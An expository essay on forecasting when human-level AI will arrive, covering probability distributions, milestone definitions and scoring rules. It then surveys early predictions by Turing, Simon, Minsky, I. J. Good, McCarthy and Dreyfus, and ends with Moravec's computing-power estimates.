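# Early Forecasts of When AI Would Arrive, and Why Narrow Date Ranges Are Hard to Justify

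## What a forecast of an arrival date claims

A timeline forecast states when artificial intelligence will reach a specified level of ability. People have argued longest about human-level AI, meaning AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. Researchers, inventors and professional forecasters have put dates on it since 1950, at first as single years or short spans and later as probabilities spread over many years. They still disagree widely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a survey from April and May of that year, the median expert expected artificial general intelligence (AGI, a common name for human-level AI) by 2050, if it comes this century at all. That November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, a group that builds scenarios of AI development, wrote in *Q3.5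 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would likely arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown.

These two statements are harder to compare than they look because they concern different events and depend on different conditions, and because a date alone shows very little of what its author believes.

### Years, ranges and distributions

The simplest timeline forecast is a point forecast, which gives a single year without a range or probabilities. A reader cannot tell whether the forecaster would be surprised to be off by two years, or by forty.

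A range without probabilities helps only a little. Rayhawk, Salamon and colleagues noted in *Changing the Frame of AI Futurism* (2009) that the inventor Ray Kurzweil gave ranges for AI's development in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* without attaching probabilities to them. "Between 2030 and 2050" might mean that a forecaster is nearly certain, or just feels that those years are likelier than others. If AI arrives in 2060, nobody can tell how wrong the forecast was.

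A probability distribution fully specifies a forecast of an arrival date. It assigns a probability to every possible arrival year, and these add up to one when combined with any probability of "never". Few people have a full distribution in mind, so researchers usually ask for a few points and fit a curve to them. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in autumn 2023. For each milestone, they asked a respondent for three pairs of a year and a probability, fitted a smooth curve to the three points, and averaged the curves. The far end of such a curve depends a good deal on the type of curve used.

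People usually summarize the whole distribution with a median and a 90% interval. The median is the year by which the forecaster thinks arrival is as likely as not. The 90% interval is a range that the forecaster thinks has a 90% chance of containing the true date. The median doesn't measure the width of the distribution. Two people can share a median of 2050 even if one would be astonished by arrival in 2060 and the other would not be surprised by 2150. A forecast is a narrow range, or a tight distribution, when most of its probability falls within a few years. Even a narrow forecast may put some probability on very distant years. One snapshot of the crowd's forecast on Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), a question on a public forecasting site, had its median in May 2027, half its probability between December 2025 and May 2030, and 1.5% beyond the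 year 2200.

The condition attached to a forecast can shift its headline date by years. The Forecasting Research Institute first asked experts for the chance of AGI before 2100, and the median answer was 80%. It then asked when AGI would arrive, assuming it did so before 2100, and the median answers were a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. If we simplify by treating these medians as one person's opinion, we can multiply them by 0.8 to remove the assumption. The chances become 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. That person would reach even odds between 2050 and 2065, later than the headline date of 2050, and would see a 20% chance that AGI doesn't arrive before 2100.

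Forecasters also speak of a hazard rate, the chance that the event happens in a given year if it has not happened before. Someone who gives 1% to each of the next hundred years begins with a hazard rate of 1%. If ninety years pass without AI, all the probability is spread over the last ten, so the hazard rate for the next year is 10%.

Whether to believe a forecaster's probabilities depends on their calibration, which is how closely they match how often the events happen. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives 90% intervals for a hundred questions, about ninety should contain the true answer. One interval is not enough to judge calibration, because it can miss even if the forecaster is well calibrated, or hit by luck. Statisticians call the narrowness of a forecast its sharpness. A forecaster can make a range of dates sharper just by leaving years out, and *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils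 in R* (2022), a guide to forecast-scoring software, treats sharpness as useful only when the forecast is also calibrated.

### The choice of milestone

The oldest milestone is the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges text with a person and a machine and has to pick out the person. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, gave participants five-minute conversations with both at once. Participants took OpenAI's GPT-4.5, instructed to adopt a humanlike persona, for the human 73% of the time. Temtsin, Kaber and Proudfoot (2025), in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, followed Turing's instructions more closely and allowed longer conversations, and only one participant mistook the machine for the person. They used the older GPT-4, so the difference in results can't be attributed to the rules alone. Still, a forecaster who had said "by 2025" would have been right under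 the first set of rules and could have been wrong under the second.

A machine that passes a conversation test may still be unable to do every job. Grace and colleagues defined that broader ability in two ways. Under the first, unaided machines can "accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers"; under the second, they can do the same for every occupation. Respondents were asked to judge only whether this was feasible, not whether anyone would adopt the machines. An occupation is roughly a set of tasks, so the two dates should be close, but the survey's 50% date was 2047 for all tasks and 2116 for all occupations. Grace and colleagues could not explain the gap, though they thought much of it might come from how the questions were asked. This is a reason to be wary of precise dates, because a change of wording that barely altered the event moved the date by 69 years.

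The Forecasting Research Institute used another definition of AGI. The system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The forecast date is when most of the panel will agree that such a system exists, which may be later than when it is built.

Lifland and colleagues distinguish an AI that could take over AI research from a further step, an AI that beats top human experts at virtually all tasks. They call the first likely in 2027 and give the second a 35–65% chance before 2028. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of an AI that could take over AI research arriving in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He also lists six things people may mean by "timelines", including a system with particular capabilities, an effect on the physical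 world, and the point after which human decisions no longer change the outcome.

Careful definitions would not end the argument, though. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organization RAND, found that people with similar training who work in the same organizations and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions, even when they mean the same thing by AGI.

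### What makes an event unprecedented

A meteorologist who gives a 70% chance of rain can count how often it rained on similar days, and she finds out by the next evening whether it rained. After a few hundred forecasts, she knows how far to trust herself. Rayhawk and colleagues described the arrival of strong AI as involving "unprecedented phenomena", which for a forecaster means roughly that there are no similar past cases to count.

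There are no past arrivals of human-level AI from which a forecaster could calculate an average wait. The forecaster can instead use a set of other past cases, called a reference class, such as technologies that people had long sought. But choosing the class is itself a judgment, and different classes give different forecasts.

Forecasters also don't get feedback on earlier guesses in time to learn from it. Sempere (2023), in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, pointed out that questions about the distant future take many years to resolve, which leaves time for very few rounds of predicting, checking and improving. The feedback forecasters do get can mislead them. Suppose a catastrophe has a 2% chance of happening each year. On average it takes fifty years to happen, and until it does, the people who said "about zero" have the better record. Likewise,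 every year that AI has not arrived has improved the record of those who said "not yet", whether or not their reasons were good.

The last difficulty is that there is no agreed list of the remaining steps. An engineer halfway through building a bridge can say what is left to build and roughly how long each part will take. When Grace and colleagues asked which occupation would be among the last that machines could fully take over, the answers included computer and mathematical work (91), the sciences (77), health care (56), management (49), and the arts, entertainment and media (39). People who disagree about what comes last can hardly estimate when it will arrive by adding up the time each step will take.

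Forecasters tend to have a story about how things will go rather than a list of possibilities. Rayhawk and colleagues built a web tool that made users assign probabilities to the separate parts of their story, such as how long computing power would keep growing or whether a nuclear war would intervene. Many users found that they had given their main storyline less than half of the total probability. If a story has five independent steps, each 80% likely to go as imagined, the chance that all five do is only 33%.

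Forecasts are also subject to structural uncertainty, which is doubt about whether the forecasting model is the right one, beyond doubt about its inputs. An interval calculated within a model doesn't account for this. Sempere observed that the rules for updating probabilities work well when a reasoner's hypotheses include the true one, but he suspected that for AI the true one is often missing, as in the general failure to foresee the rise of large language models. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues inferred from a rough estimate by METR, a group that evaluates AI models, that AI was speeding up AI progress by 1.7 times. Less than three months earlier, they had published forecasts from a detailed model, and even its most aggressive version gave under a 4% chance of a speedup that large or larger in November. The mismatch could have been due to chance or to error in METR's estimate,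 but Lifland and colleagues looked for what was wrong with the model.

Some AI milestones are less unprecedented than others, and forecasters can learn from the nearer ones because they resolve quickly. In the spring 2026 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute also asked how long a software task AI could complete with 80% success by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert needs. The median expert said 3.4 hours, and by 8 May METR had measured 3 hours and 6 minutes. How much forecasters can learn from this about the date of human-level AI depends on how task length relates to everything else people do, which is still a matter of judgment.

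### Two forecasters and one century

Suppose human-level AI will certainly arrive within the next hundred years, and two people forecast the year. Forecaster A spreads 90% of her probability evenly over a ten-year window and the other 10% evenly over the remaining ninety years. Forecaster B puts 1% on every year. If AI arrives inside the window, A will have given the true year nine times as much probability as B did, and if it arrives outside, one ninth as much.

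Comparing forecasts fairly requires a scoring rule, and some rules reward forecasters for reporting something other than what they believe. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, call a rule strictly proper if a forecaster can minimize her expected penalty only by stating exactly what she believes. They credit John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, with first stating the idea clearly in 1956.

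The logarithmic score, which the statistician I. J. Good proposed in 1952, is such a rule. The penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. With base-two logarithms, the penalty is measured in bits. It is one bit for an outcome given a probability of one half, two bits for one quarter, and three bits for one eighth. *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018) explains that, over many independent predictions, the score ranks forecasters by the product of the probabilities they gave to everything that happened.

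| | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability on each year in the window | 9% | 1% |
| Probability on each year outside it | 0.11% | 1% |
| Penalty if AI arrives in the window | 3.5 bits | 6.6 bits |
| Penalty if AI arrives outside it | 9.8 bits | 6.6 bits |

A scores about 3.17 bits more than B when her window is right and 3.17 bits less when it is wrong. If the window's real chance is *q*, her average advantage is (2*q* − 1) × 3.17 bits, which is positive only when *q* exceeds 50%. Suppose they make ten such forecasts, each about a different technology. If six windows are right, the product of the probabilities A gave to the actual outcomes is 81 times B's, and if four are right, B's product is 81 times A's.

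Suppose A gives a 90% chance that AI will arrive within a narrow range of dates, and B gives a 10% chance. A's odds are 9 to 1, and B's are 1 to 9. For B to come to agree with A, B would need evidence that is 81 times as likely to appear if AI arrives within that range as if it arrives outside it. A confident forecast of a narrow range needs a basis of about that strength.

Beating B is also a low standard. If the window's real chance is 60%, A beats B on average, but a third forecaster who put 60% on the window would beat them both. Had A been more confident and put 99% on her window, its real chance would have to be higher, about 66%, for her to beat B on average. Going from 90% to 100% would increase her probability for the true year by only a ninth when she is right, and would give her an infinite penalty when she is wrong. A point forecast, taken literally, puts 100% on a single year.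 *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (2011) demonstrates that the logarithmic score favours caution in general. When the real chance of something is 70%, a forecaster who says 50% scores better on average than one who says 90%, although both are off by the same amount.

A defender of narrow ranges could fairly object that this rule gives no credit for a near miss. A date one year past the window gives A the same penalty as a date sixty years past it. *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2020) counts it as an advantage that the score depends only on the probability of what happened, because this gives the score a direct meaning in bits. But Waghmare and Ziegel also describe a strictly proper rule, the continuous ranked probability score, that takes distance into account and so gives a narrow forecast credit for missing by only a few years. Suppose A's window is years 21 to 30 and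 AI arrives in year 31. Summed year by year, this second rule gives A a penalty of about 3.5 and B about 12, so A does better despite her miss. If AI arrives in year 90, A's penalty is about 57 and B's about 24.

B's forecast is flawed too. He rules out "never", and he treats next year and the hundredth year as equally likely, as if nobody knew anything about AI. People do know what machines can already do, how fast computing power has grown, and what AI researchers expect. Each of these may justify moving some probability from B's even spread into a window, and each should be judged by how narrow a range it can support.

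## Dates given by the first AI researchers, 1950 to 1980

The first people to predict when AI would arrive knew the computers of their time as well as anyone, and several had written the programs that made the idea seem practical. Their dates are now a common example of overconfidence. Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, traced many of them to their original sources and concluded that the hype was real and peaked between 1956 and 1973, but that people commonly exaggerate it. The original statements often include conditions and doubts that the famous quotations leave out.

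### Turing's fifty years

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the mathematician Alan Turing proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a game. In the first version, a man and a woman sit out of sight of an interrogator, who sends them typed questions and tries to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, while the woman tries to help. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would go wrong as often if a machine took the man's place. Later in the paper, a man takes the woman's part, and people now call this contest between person and machine the Turing test.

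In 1950, Alan Turing predicted that in about fifty years a computer with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ binary digits would play the imitation game well enough that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes. Fooling people three times in ten in a short conversation requires much less than human-level AI. Turing also hoped that machines would eventually compete with people in all purely intellectual fields, but he gave no date for that.

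Turing wrote that he had no very convincing positive arguments for his fifty-year forecast, and that the only really satisfactory support would come from waiting until the end of the century and running the experiment. Estimates of the brain's storage ran from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ binary digits. Turing leaned towards the low end, and he thought 10⁹ would be enough for the imitation game because most of the brain's capacity probably went on storing visual impressions. A store of 10⁷ was already practicable. Speed was no obstacle, since the parts of a computer that resembled nerve cells worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells do. Turing produced about a thousand digits of program a day, so he reckoned that about sixty people might finish the programming in fifty years if they never had to throw anything away.

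Sixty people writing a thousand digits a day for fifty years would produce about 1.1 billion digits, roughly the storage Turing thought the imitation game needed. This is an estimate of labor, about 3,000 working years. At the same rate, six hundred programmers would need five years and six would need five hundred. Turing didn't expect anyone to write the program this way. He preferred to program something like a child's mind and then teach it, and he didn't estimate how long it would take to find out how. His fifty-year figure was a conjecture, and he defended publishing conjectures as long as readers could tell them from proved facts.

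The fifty years Turing allowed ended in 2000. GPT-4.5 easily met his threshold in five-minute conversations in a study Jones and Bergen published in 2025, and some weaker system may have met it a little earlier. Even so, his forecast was off by roughly two decades, although he had defined the milestone with unusual care.

### Simon on chess and on work

On 14 November 1957 Herbert Simon gave a talk, written with Allen Newell, at the banquet of the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh. The talk, published as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958), contained four predictions for the next ten years. A computer would be the world's chess champion, unless the rules barred it. A computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem. A computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value. Most theories in psychology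 would take the form of computer programs, or of qualitative statements about programs.

Simon based his forecasts on the programs that already existed and the speed at which research was moving. One program had learned to tell the letter O from the letter A. Another, which he and Newell had written with J. C. Shaw, found proofs of mathematical theorems. Other computers designed small electric motors, played fair checkers, played rudimentary chess, or composed music in the style of Palestrina. He also warned that successful examples were still very few. He gave no year for the talk's broadest claim, that machines would come to handle the same range of problems as the human mind, and said only that it would happen "in a visible future".

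The chess prediction is the easiest to check because it doesn't depend on judging whether a theorem is important or a piece of music is good. It took forty years to come true, four times as long as Simon had allowed. *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020), a post on the blog Conversable Economist, notes that IBM's Deep Blue did not beat Garry Kasparov in a match until 1997, and that it needed vastly more computing power than anyone had in 1957.

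Some listeners doubted him from the start. According to Gigerenzer and Goldstein, the speech drew heavy criticism from psychologists and mathematicians, including Richard Bellman, who introduced dynamic programming. A chess player quoted in the Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon* recalled that he had read the articles about Newell, Simon and Shaw's chess program, which he thought were the basis for the prediction, and had laughed because he knew too much about chess. His memory of having been right may be unreliable, but he was judging the same program as Simon, with some added knowledge of how far a beginner is from a champion.

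Early AI researchers also overestimated the importance of chess. Muehlhauser quotes a 1983 history by Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck, which reports that the young AI scientists of the 1950s and 1960s believed that anyone who got to the essence of great chess would have reached the core of human intellectual behavior. This proved wrong when Deep Blue beat the world champion but could do almost nothing else. Even if Simon's forecast about chess had been exactly right, it would have been a poor guide to when human-level AI would arrive.

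His other famous date is from 1960, when he wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable "of doing any work that a man can do". Quoted alone, this is a forecast of human-level AI by 1980. Muehlhauser gives the surrounding passage, in which Simon was forecasting which occupations people would have in 1980. Simon used the economic doctrine of comparative advantage, which holds that each party should do the work at which it is relatively most productive. He concluded that people would keep jobs in rough and irregular surroundings, such as operating earth-moving equipment, along with some kinds of problem solving and face-to-face services. He described this as armchair analysis.

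Muehlhauser takes the context as a reason to doubt that Simon meant human-level AI at all, but it isn't conclusive. Comparative advantage applies even when one party is better at everything, so Simon could consistently have expected people to keep driving bulldozers even if machines could drive them better. The context does show that he did not expect machines to have taken over all work by 1980. Read literally, the forecast failed badly. Daniel Crevier, whose history of the field Muehlhauser quotes, judged that at the end of the 1970s the intelligent machine seemed no closer than it had ten years before.

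### Minsky, and a quotation he denied

Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, gave vaguer time frames. In 1961 he said that machines "may" surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime". If that included his own lifetime, the period lasted fifty-five years, since he was then 33 and died in 2016. The word "may" makes the statement almost impossible to refute, however long the period.

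By 1967 Marvin Minsky no longer hedged his forecast. He wrote that he was convinced that within a generation few "compartments of intellect" would remain outside the machine's realm, and that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". If a generation is twenty-five or thirty years, he was predicting this for some time between 1992 and 1997. As evidence he listed machines that could play games, learn to play them, or handle abstract mathematical problems and expressions in ordinary language. By 1997 a computer could beat the world chess champion, but none could hold an ordinary conversation for long, and machines still couldn't do most kinds of intellectual work.

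In a November 1970 article in *Life* magazine, Brad Darrach quoted Minsky as saying that "in from three to eight years" there would be a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being, able to read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics. That would be a narrow and early range, 1973 to 1978, and people still cite the quotation as the height of AI hype.

Minsky probably never said what Darrach's article quotes him as saying. In the evidence Muehlhauser collected, two histories of AI, by McCorduck and by Crevier, report that Minsky denied the quotation when the article came out and wrote a rebuttal. In an interview published in 1997, Minsky called it "made up". Bert Raphael, who had spent a lot of time with Darrach for the article, told McCorduck that many of its direct quotations were imaginary or completely out of context. Raphael also said that Darrach described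 watching the robot Shakey hurry from office to office, although the team was changing computer systems during his visit and never demonstrated anything for him. The article misspells the robot's name, calls Alan Turing "Ronald", and describes Shakey as able to explore the moon for months on its own. According to Crevier, Shakey could barely manage a straight corridor.

The denial has weak points too. Muehlhauser could not find a copy of the rebuttal, and Minsky described what he had believed in 1970 only decades later. But Minsky had allowed a "generation" in print just three years before, so "three to eight years" would have been a drastically shorter estimate. The quotation is too doubtful to count as a forecast. Darrach's claim that other researchers commonly asked for fifteen years comes from the same article and is no more reliable.

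### I. J. Good's ranges

Unlike the others, I. J. Good, the statistician who proposed the logarithmic score, put explicit limits on his guess. In a lecture at IBM in December 1958, which the company printed as *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959), he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take "20 years multiplied or divided by 1 1/2". That gives a range of a little over 13 years to 30 years, or about 1972 to 1989. This form suits a waiting time because it allows ten years for a late arrival and only about seven for an early one.

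Good's guess applied only if someone built such a brain within the next hundred years, which he thought was "odds on", or better than even. He did not say how sure he was of the range. For example, if he gave 60% to success within the century and, given success, 90% to the range, the chance of an artificial brain between 1972 and 1989 would be 54%. The chance of one at some other time in the hundred years would be 6%, and the chance of one later or never would be 40%.

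Suppose 1989 passes without an artificial brain. If half of that 6% lay after 1989, the forecaster has 3% left for the rest of the hundred years and 40% for "later or never". He should then put the chance of success in the remaining seventy years at only about 7%. Hardly anyone would do this. Most people would decide that the twenty-year range had been a bad estimate and pick a later date, which means they were never as sure of the range as its width implied. Any narrow range can be fairly tested by asking what the forecaster would believe the day after it ends.

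Good listed reasons for and against expecting an early date. One reason against was the huge number of neurons in the human cortex, which he put at about five billion. But electronic components might within ten years be small, cheap, more reliable than neurons and perhaps a million times as fast. Engineers could also choose intelligently, whereas evolution had been blind and wasteful, though it had had a very long time and a wide area to work in. Programs that simulated intelligence on ordinary computers had had some limited success. These are sensible reasons to think an artificial brain possible, but it is hard to see how any of them supports an estimate of twenty years rather than sixty.

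The same lecture shows how little research Good could draw on. Its main subject was the perceptron, Frank Rosenblatt's early artificial neural network. Good told his audience that Rosenblatt had said his own latest mathematical results were incorrect, that as far as Good knew nobody had properly reported the experiments, and that there was a rumor that a perceptron could tell squares from circles. He offered a date anyway because anyone deciding how much to spend on artificial brains had to guess the probability of various degrees of success.

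*The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962) gave a single year instead of a range. Good now expected machines that would set off an explosive development in science, and "for what it is worth" he guessed 1978, exactly twenty years after the IBM lecture. He still gave a range for the cost, 10 to the power 8.7 ± 1.0 dollars, or between about $50 million and $5 billion. He based this estimate on the ten billion neurons he now gave the cortex and the hundred or so connecting branches on each, and he recognized that the speed of electronics might make it too high. For the date, he relied on an argument about evolution. Life had taken billions of years to produce a human baby, but only the last million of those were spent in human form. So the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, and a baby's would follow at many times the expense.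 Even if he was right about which step was hardest, the argument gives no way to estimate how long that step would take.

Good added that he might be wrong, and that machines might hit a ceiling and remain merely "fantastically useful" for retrieving information, translating languages and writing uninspired poetry. He thought it more likely than not that there was no such ceiling.

His best-known paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, appeared in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever, and judged it "more probable than not" that someone would build one within the twentieth century. This puts his median estimate before 2001 but doesn't give the rest of the probability distribution. The forecast is much less specific than "1978", and another remark in the paper suggests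 that he had already abandoned that date. He expected that what people and machines achieved together by about 1980 would encourage large grants for further development, which implies that the ultraintelligent machine would not yet have been built.

Good called these conclusions opinions and said that, at the time, they had to be. His paper describes estimating the probabilities of events that have never occurred as a main difficulty in information retrieval, and says that such estimates need some nontrivial theory even in simple cases. He was writing about memory and documents there, and did not apply the remark to his own forecast.

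In 1970 he again gave a range, in *Some future social repercussions of computers*. The abstract describes dividing computers into thirteen generations, five of them still to come, and uses the history of computing as a basis for prediction. Muehlhauser found the range in the article itself, which predicts an ultraintelligent machine "c. 1994 ± 10".

| Year of Good's statement | What would arrive | Date given | Years ahead |
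|---|---|---|---|
| 1958 (printed 1959) | A really useful artificial brain | About 1972 to 1989, if within a century | 13 to 30 |
| 1962 | Machines that set off an explosion in science | 1978 | 16 |
| 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine | More likely than not by the end of 2000 | Up to 35 |
| 1970 | An ultraintelligent machine | 1984 to 2004 | 14 to 34 |

It is reasonable to compare Good's dates because he thought the milestones, though worded differently, would come close together. In 1958 he argued that no artificial brain would be really useful until it was near the size at which it could help design a better one. Between 1958 and 1970 his central guess moved sixteen years later, from 1978 to 1994, and the wait grew from twenty years to twenty-four. His range widened only from seventeen years to twenty, although his central guess had moved by more than the ten years he now allowed on either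 side. No ultraintelligent machine had appeared by 2004, the end of the last range.

### Ranges of a factor of fifty or a hundred

Other researchers were less precise. In his widely read 1960 paper "Man-Computer Symbiosis", the psychologist and computer scientist J. C. R. Licklider argued for developing close partnerships in which people set the goals and computers did the routine work. He cited an Air Force study group's estimate that machines alone would not do much thinking or problem solving of military significance until 1980. That left perhaps five years to develop the partnership and 15 years to use it, but Licklider added, as Muehlhauser quotes him, that "the 15 may be 10 or 500". Taken literally, the period of partnership would end between 1975 and 2465.

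Licklider could give a range as wide as ten to five hundred years because his proposal did not depend on the date. He thought the years of partnership between people and computers would be the most creative and exciting in intellectual history, however many there were, and that was reason enough to start. A government deciding whether to train another generation of translators would have found the range much less useful.

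John McCarthy, who founded the Stanford AI project, gave the other famous wide range. A 1977 article quotes him as saying that AI needed conceptual breakthroughs and would take "five to 500 years". He put the requirement at "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins first. In 1981 Minsky attributed a version of the remark to him with "four to 400". The remark is partly a joke, but the order is serious, because nobody can schedule conceptual breakthroughs, while a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project can be scheduled once they exist.

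Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, draw the same distinction between grind and insight. Managers can often estimate how long a known kind of work will take, but they have no similar basis for estimating a problem that needs a new idea. Their example is the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical conjecture that was still open when they wrote, despite many people's work on it. They ask how anyone would predict the date of a proof, and argue that if building AI is as hard as that, forecasts of its date need much larger error bars.

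McCarthy's range is wide but still informative. It runs from 5 to 500 years, a factor of ten either side of fifty, while Good's first range was a factor of one and a half either side of twenty. McCarthy attached no probabilities, but if he had thought AI equally likely to arrive during each doubling of the wait (from five years to ten, from ten to twenty, and so on up to 500), he would have given it about a 15% chance of arriving by 1987, 30% by 1997 and 50% by 2027. A funder could have used those probabilities, and they would have been consistent with AI failing to arrive in the 1980s.

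McCarthy's range most likely widened after the early hopes for AI had failed, so it doesn't show that he was cautious in the early years. Muehlhauser could not trace the remark to any date before 1977. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that McCarthy had started the Stanford project in 1963 with the goal of building a fully intelligent machine in a decade, and in 2006 McCarthy recalled that AI had turned out to be harder than the founders thought.

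### Dreyfus and other doubters

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus published the most substantial criticism of the time in "Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence", a 1965 report for RAND. He saw a pattern across the field of early success, then lofty claims, then unexpected difficulties and disappointment. He argued that this happened because people understand ambiguous sentences from context and recognize objects unconsciously, while the programs of the time worked through explicit steps. According to Armstrong and colleagues, he correctly predicted that the optimism of 1965 would fade and that decent chess programs were still a long way off.

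Dreyfus's argument matters for forecasting even though it doesn't supply a rival date. If early success usually comes before a stall, the speed of early progress is a bad measure of how much work remains. Simon, who extrapolated from the programs of 1957 to a chess champion by 1967, may have been relying on the field's easiest period. And if the methods of the day could not lead to human-level AI, its arrival depended on when somebody would find better ones, and there was no schedule for that. Both points support a later forecast with a much wider date range.

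The evidence doesn't justify a forecast of "never", although Dreyfus sometimes wrote as if it did. He often said that a task was impossible for a digital computer, but Muehlhauser found that elsewhere in the report Dreyfus makes clear he meant a digital computer programmed with the techniques then in use. Anyone who took the loose phrasing literally would have been wrong, since later systems that handle ambiguity and context well also run on digital computers.

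Muehlhauser expected to side with the detractors of Dreyfus's report, but concluded that its criticisms were largely correct, and for roughly the right reasons. AI researchers rarely replied to it at the time, and often misrepresented it when they did. Dreyfus was a combative outsider with no background in computing. Armstrong and colleagues admit that any reasonable test of expertise applied in the 1960s would have favored the AI researchers over him. Not every skeptic was worth hearing. In 1961 the librarian Mortimer Taube argued that Gödel's incompleteness theorem ruled out machine intelligence, but Muehlhauser found that he never seemed to explain why the theorem wouldn't also rule out intelligent brains.

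Some people in computing had doubts too. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had helped organize the 1956 conference at Dartmouth College that gave AI its name. At a 1961 panel, he suggested that tasks such as pattern recognition and translation might need a different type of computer that would be very hard to invent. In 1963 he expected problem-solving programs to bring remarkable advances within ten or twenty years, but thought that machines smarter than people were a long way off, if they ever came.

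John Pierce, who directed research at Bell Labs, spoke at the same panel and said that he was no expert on computers. McCarthy told him that his general picture was almost completely false because it was based on computers as they were then. Minsky then offered to bet that the IBM 704, a computer of the 1950s, could read printed letters faster than a person if someone programmed it properly. Pierce replied that these were nice bets, but asked how long he would have to wait and whether he would live to see it. Minsky had not given a deadline, and without one he could never lose the bet.

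### What the dates rested on

The prominent founders of AI were optimistic about how soon human-level AI would arrive, but they were only a small part of the field. Muehlhauser found that the vast majority of early AI publications don't discuss when it might arrive, and he suspects that researchers who expected a long wait had less reason to write about it. A 1972 survey of computer scientists partly supports this, since more of them thought human-level systems were over fifty years away than under twenty.

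In 1955, McCarthy, Minsky, Shannon and Nathaniel Rochester of IBM proposed the Dartmouth conference, suggesting that ten people working for a summer could make a significant advance on problems such as getting machines to use language, form concepts and improve themselves. Armstrong and colleagues later reconstructed the reasoning behind this optimism. The four had spent years turning complicated problems into simple models and then improving the models, and these problems looked similar. Computers already did calculations that only highly skilled people had been able to do, so it seemed natural to suppose that they would soon manage things any child can do, such as understanding a sentence. Nobody had yet learned that tasks that are easy for people are often very hard to program.

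The founders did have a reference class, the problems they had already solved, but it included only problems simple enough for the computers of the early 1950s. Armstrong and colleagues mention the IBM 701, which had 73,728 bits of memory, less than a ten-thousandth of what Turing thought a machine would need to hold a five-minute conversation. Expecting AI from machines of that size meant assuming that most of what the brain does is unnecessary for intelligence. In 1955 there was little reason to believe this, although nobody could disprove it.

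The founders also got no feedback on their predictions in time to correct them. Armstrong and colleagues review research on expert judgment, which finds that experts do well on repeated tasks with quick feedback and badly on unique tasks without it. A programmer in 1957 found out within days whether a program worked, but he had to wait ten years to find out whether his prediction about a computer chess champion was right, and by then he had made several more predictions.

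None of this can justify a range as narrow as Simon's ten years or Good's seventeen. Evidence supports a narrow range only if we would be much less likely to see it when the true date lies outside that range. If human-level AI had been a century away in 1958, everything on Simon's and Good's lists would have been the same: the cortex would have had as many neurons, transistors would have been as fast, evolution would have been as wasteful, and a computer would still have played fair checkers.

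Muehlhauser thought that if he had studied the subject at the time for under fifteen hours, mostly by talking with optimists such as Simon and Minsky, he might well have shared their optimism. If he had studied it for more than forty hours and for a serious purpose, such as working as an analyst for a funder, he thought he would probably have ended up closer to Shannon and Pierce. He couldn't be certain, because he already knew how the forecasts had turned out. An analyst in the 1960s would also have had more reason to trust the experts than one today, since most of the research showing how poorly experts forecast had not yet appeared.

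The figures for storage and neurons had one advantage over the lists of clever programs, because progress in hardware could be counted. A forecaster who assumed that ideas would advance as fast as hardware could read a date off a graph. Shannon expected components to shrink greatly within a decade, but he saw no way to say when someone would work out how to connect ten billion of them into a brain.

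## Dates derived from computing power, 1988 to 2011

Hans Moravec, who had been a student of McCarthy's at Stanford, drew such a graph in the 1970s and kept revising it for decades. To use this method, a forecaster estimates how many operations a second the human brain performs, then extends the historical curve of computer speed into the future, either for the world's fastest machines or for whatever a fixed sum of money will buy. The year in which the curve reaches the brain's figure is only the year in which a computer will have as much raw power as a brain. To forecast human-level AI, the forecaster has to add time for working out what to run on the computer, or assume that this takes no extra time.

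### From the retina to a year

In the early 1970s Moravec was trying to get a computer to judge distances from pairs of camera images. He recalled in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004) that his mainframe ran about a million operations a second, far too slow for this task, let alone for everything a nervous system does. By comparing switching in the brain with switching in computer circuits, he estimated that matching the brain would take roughly a trillion (10¹²) operations a second. The price of a transistor had been falling a hundredfold every decade, and Intel now made a whole computer on one chip. Moravec figured that a project on the scale of Apollo could connect a million such chips in about ten years for a few billion dollars. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1978), he still thought that the millionfold gap could close within ten years and that machines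 might equal people by the next decade.

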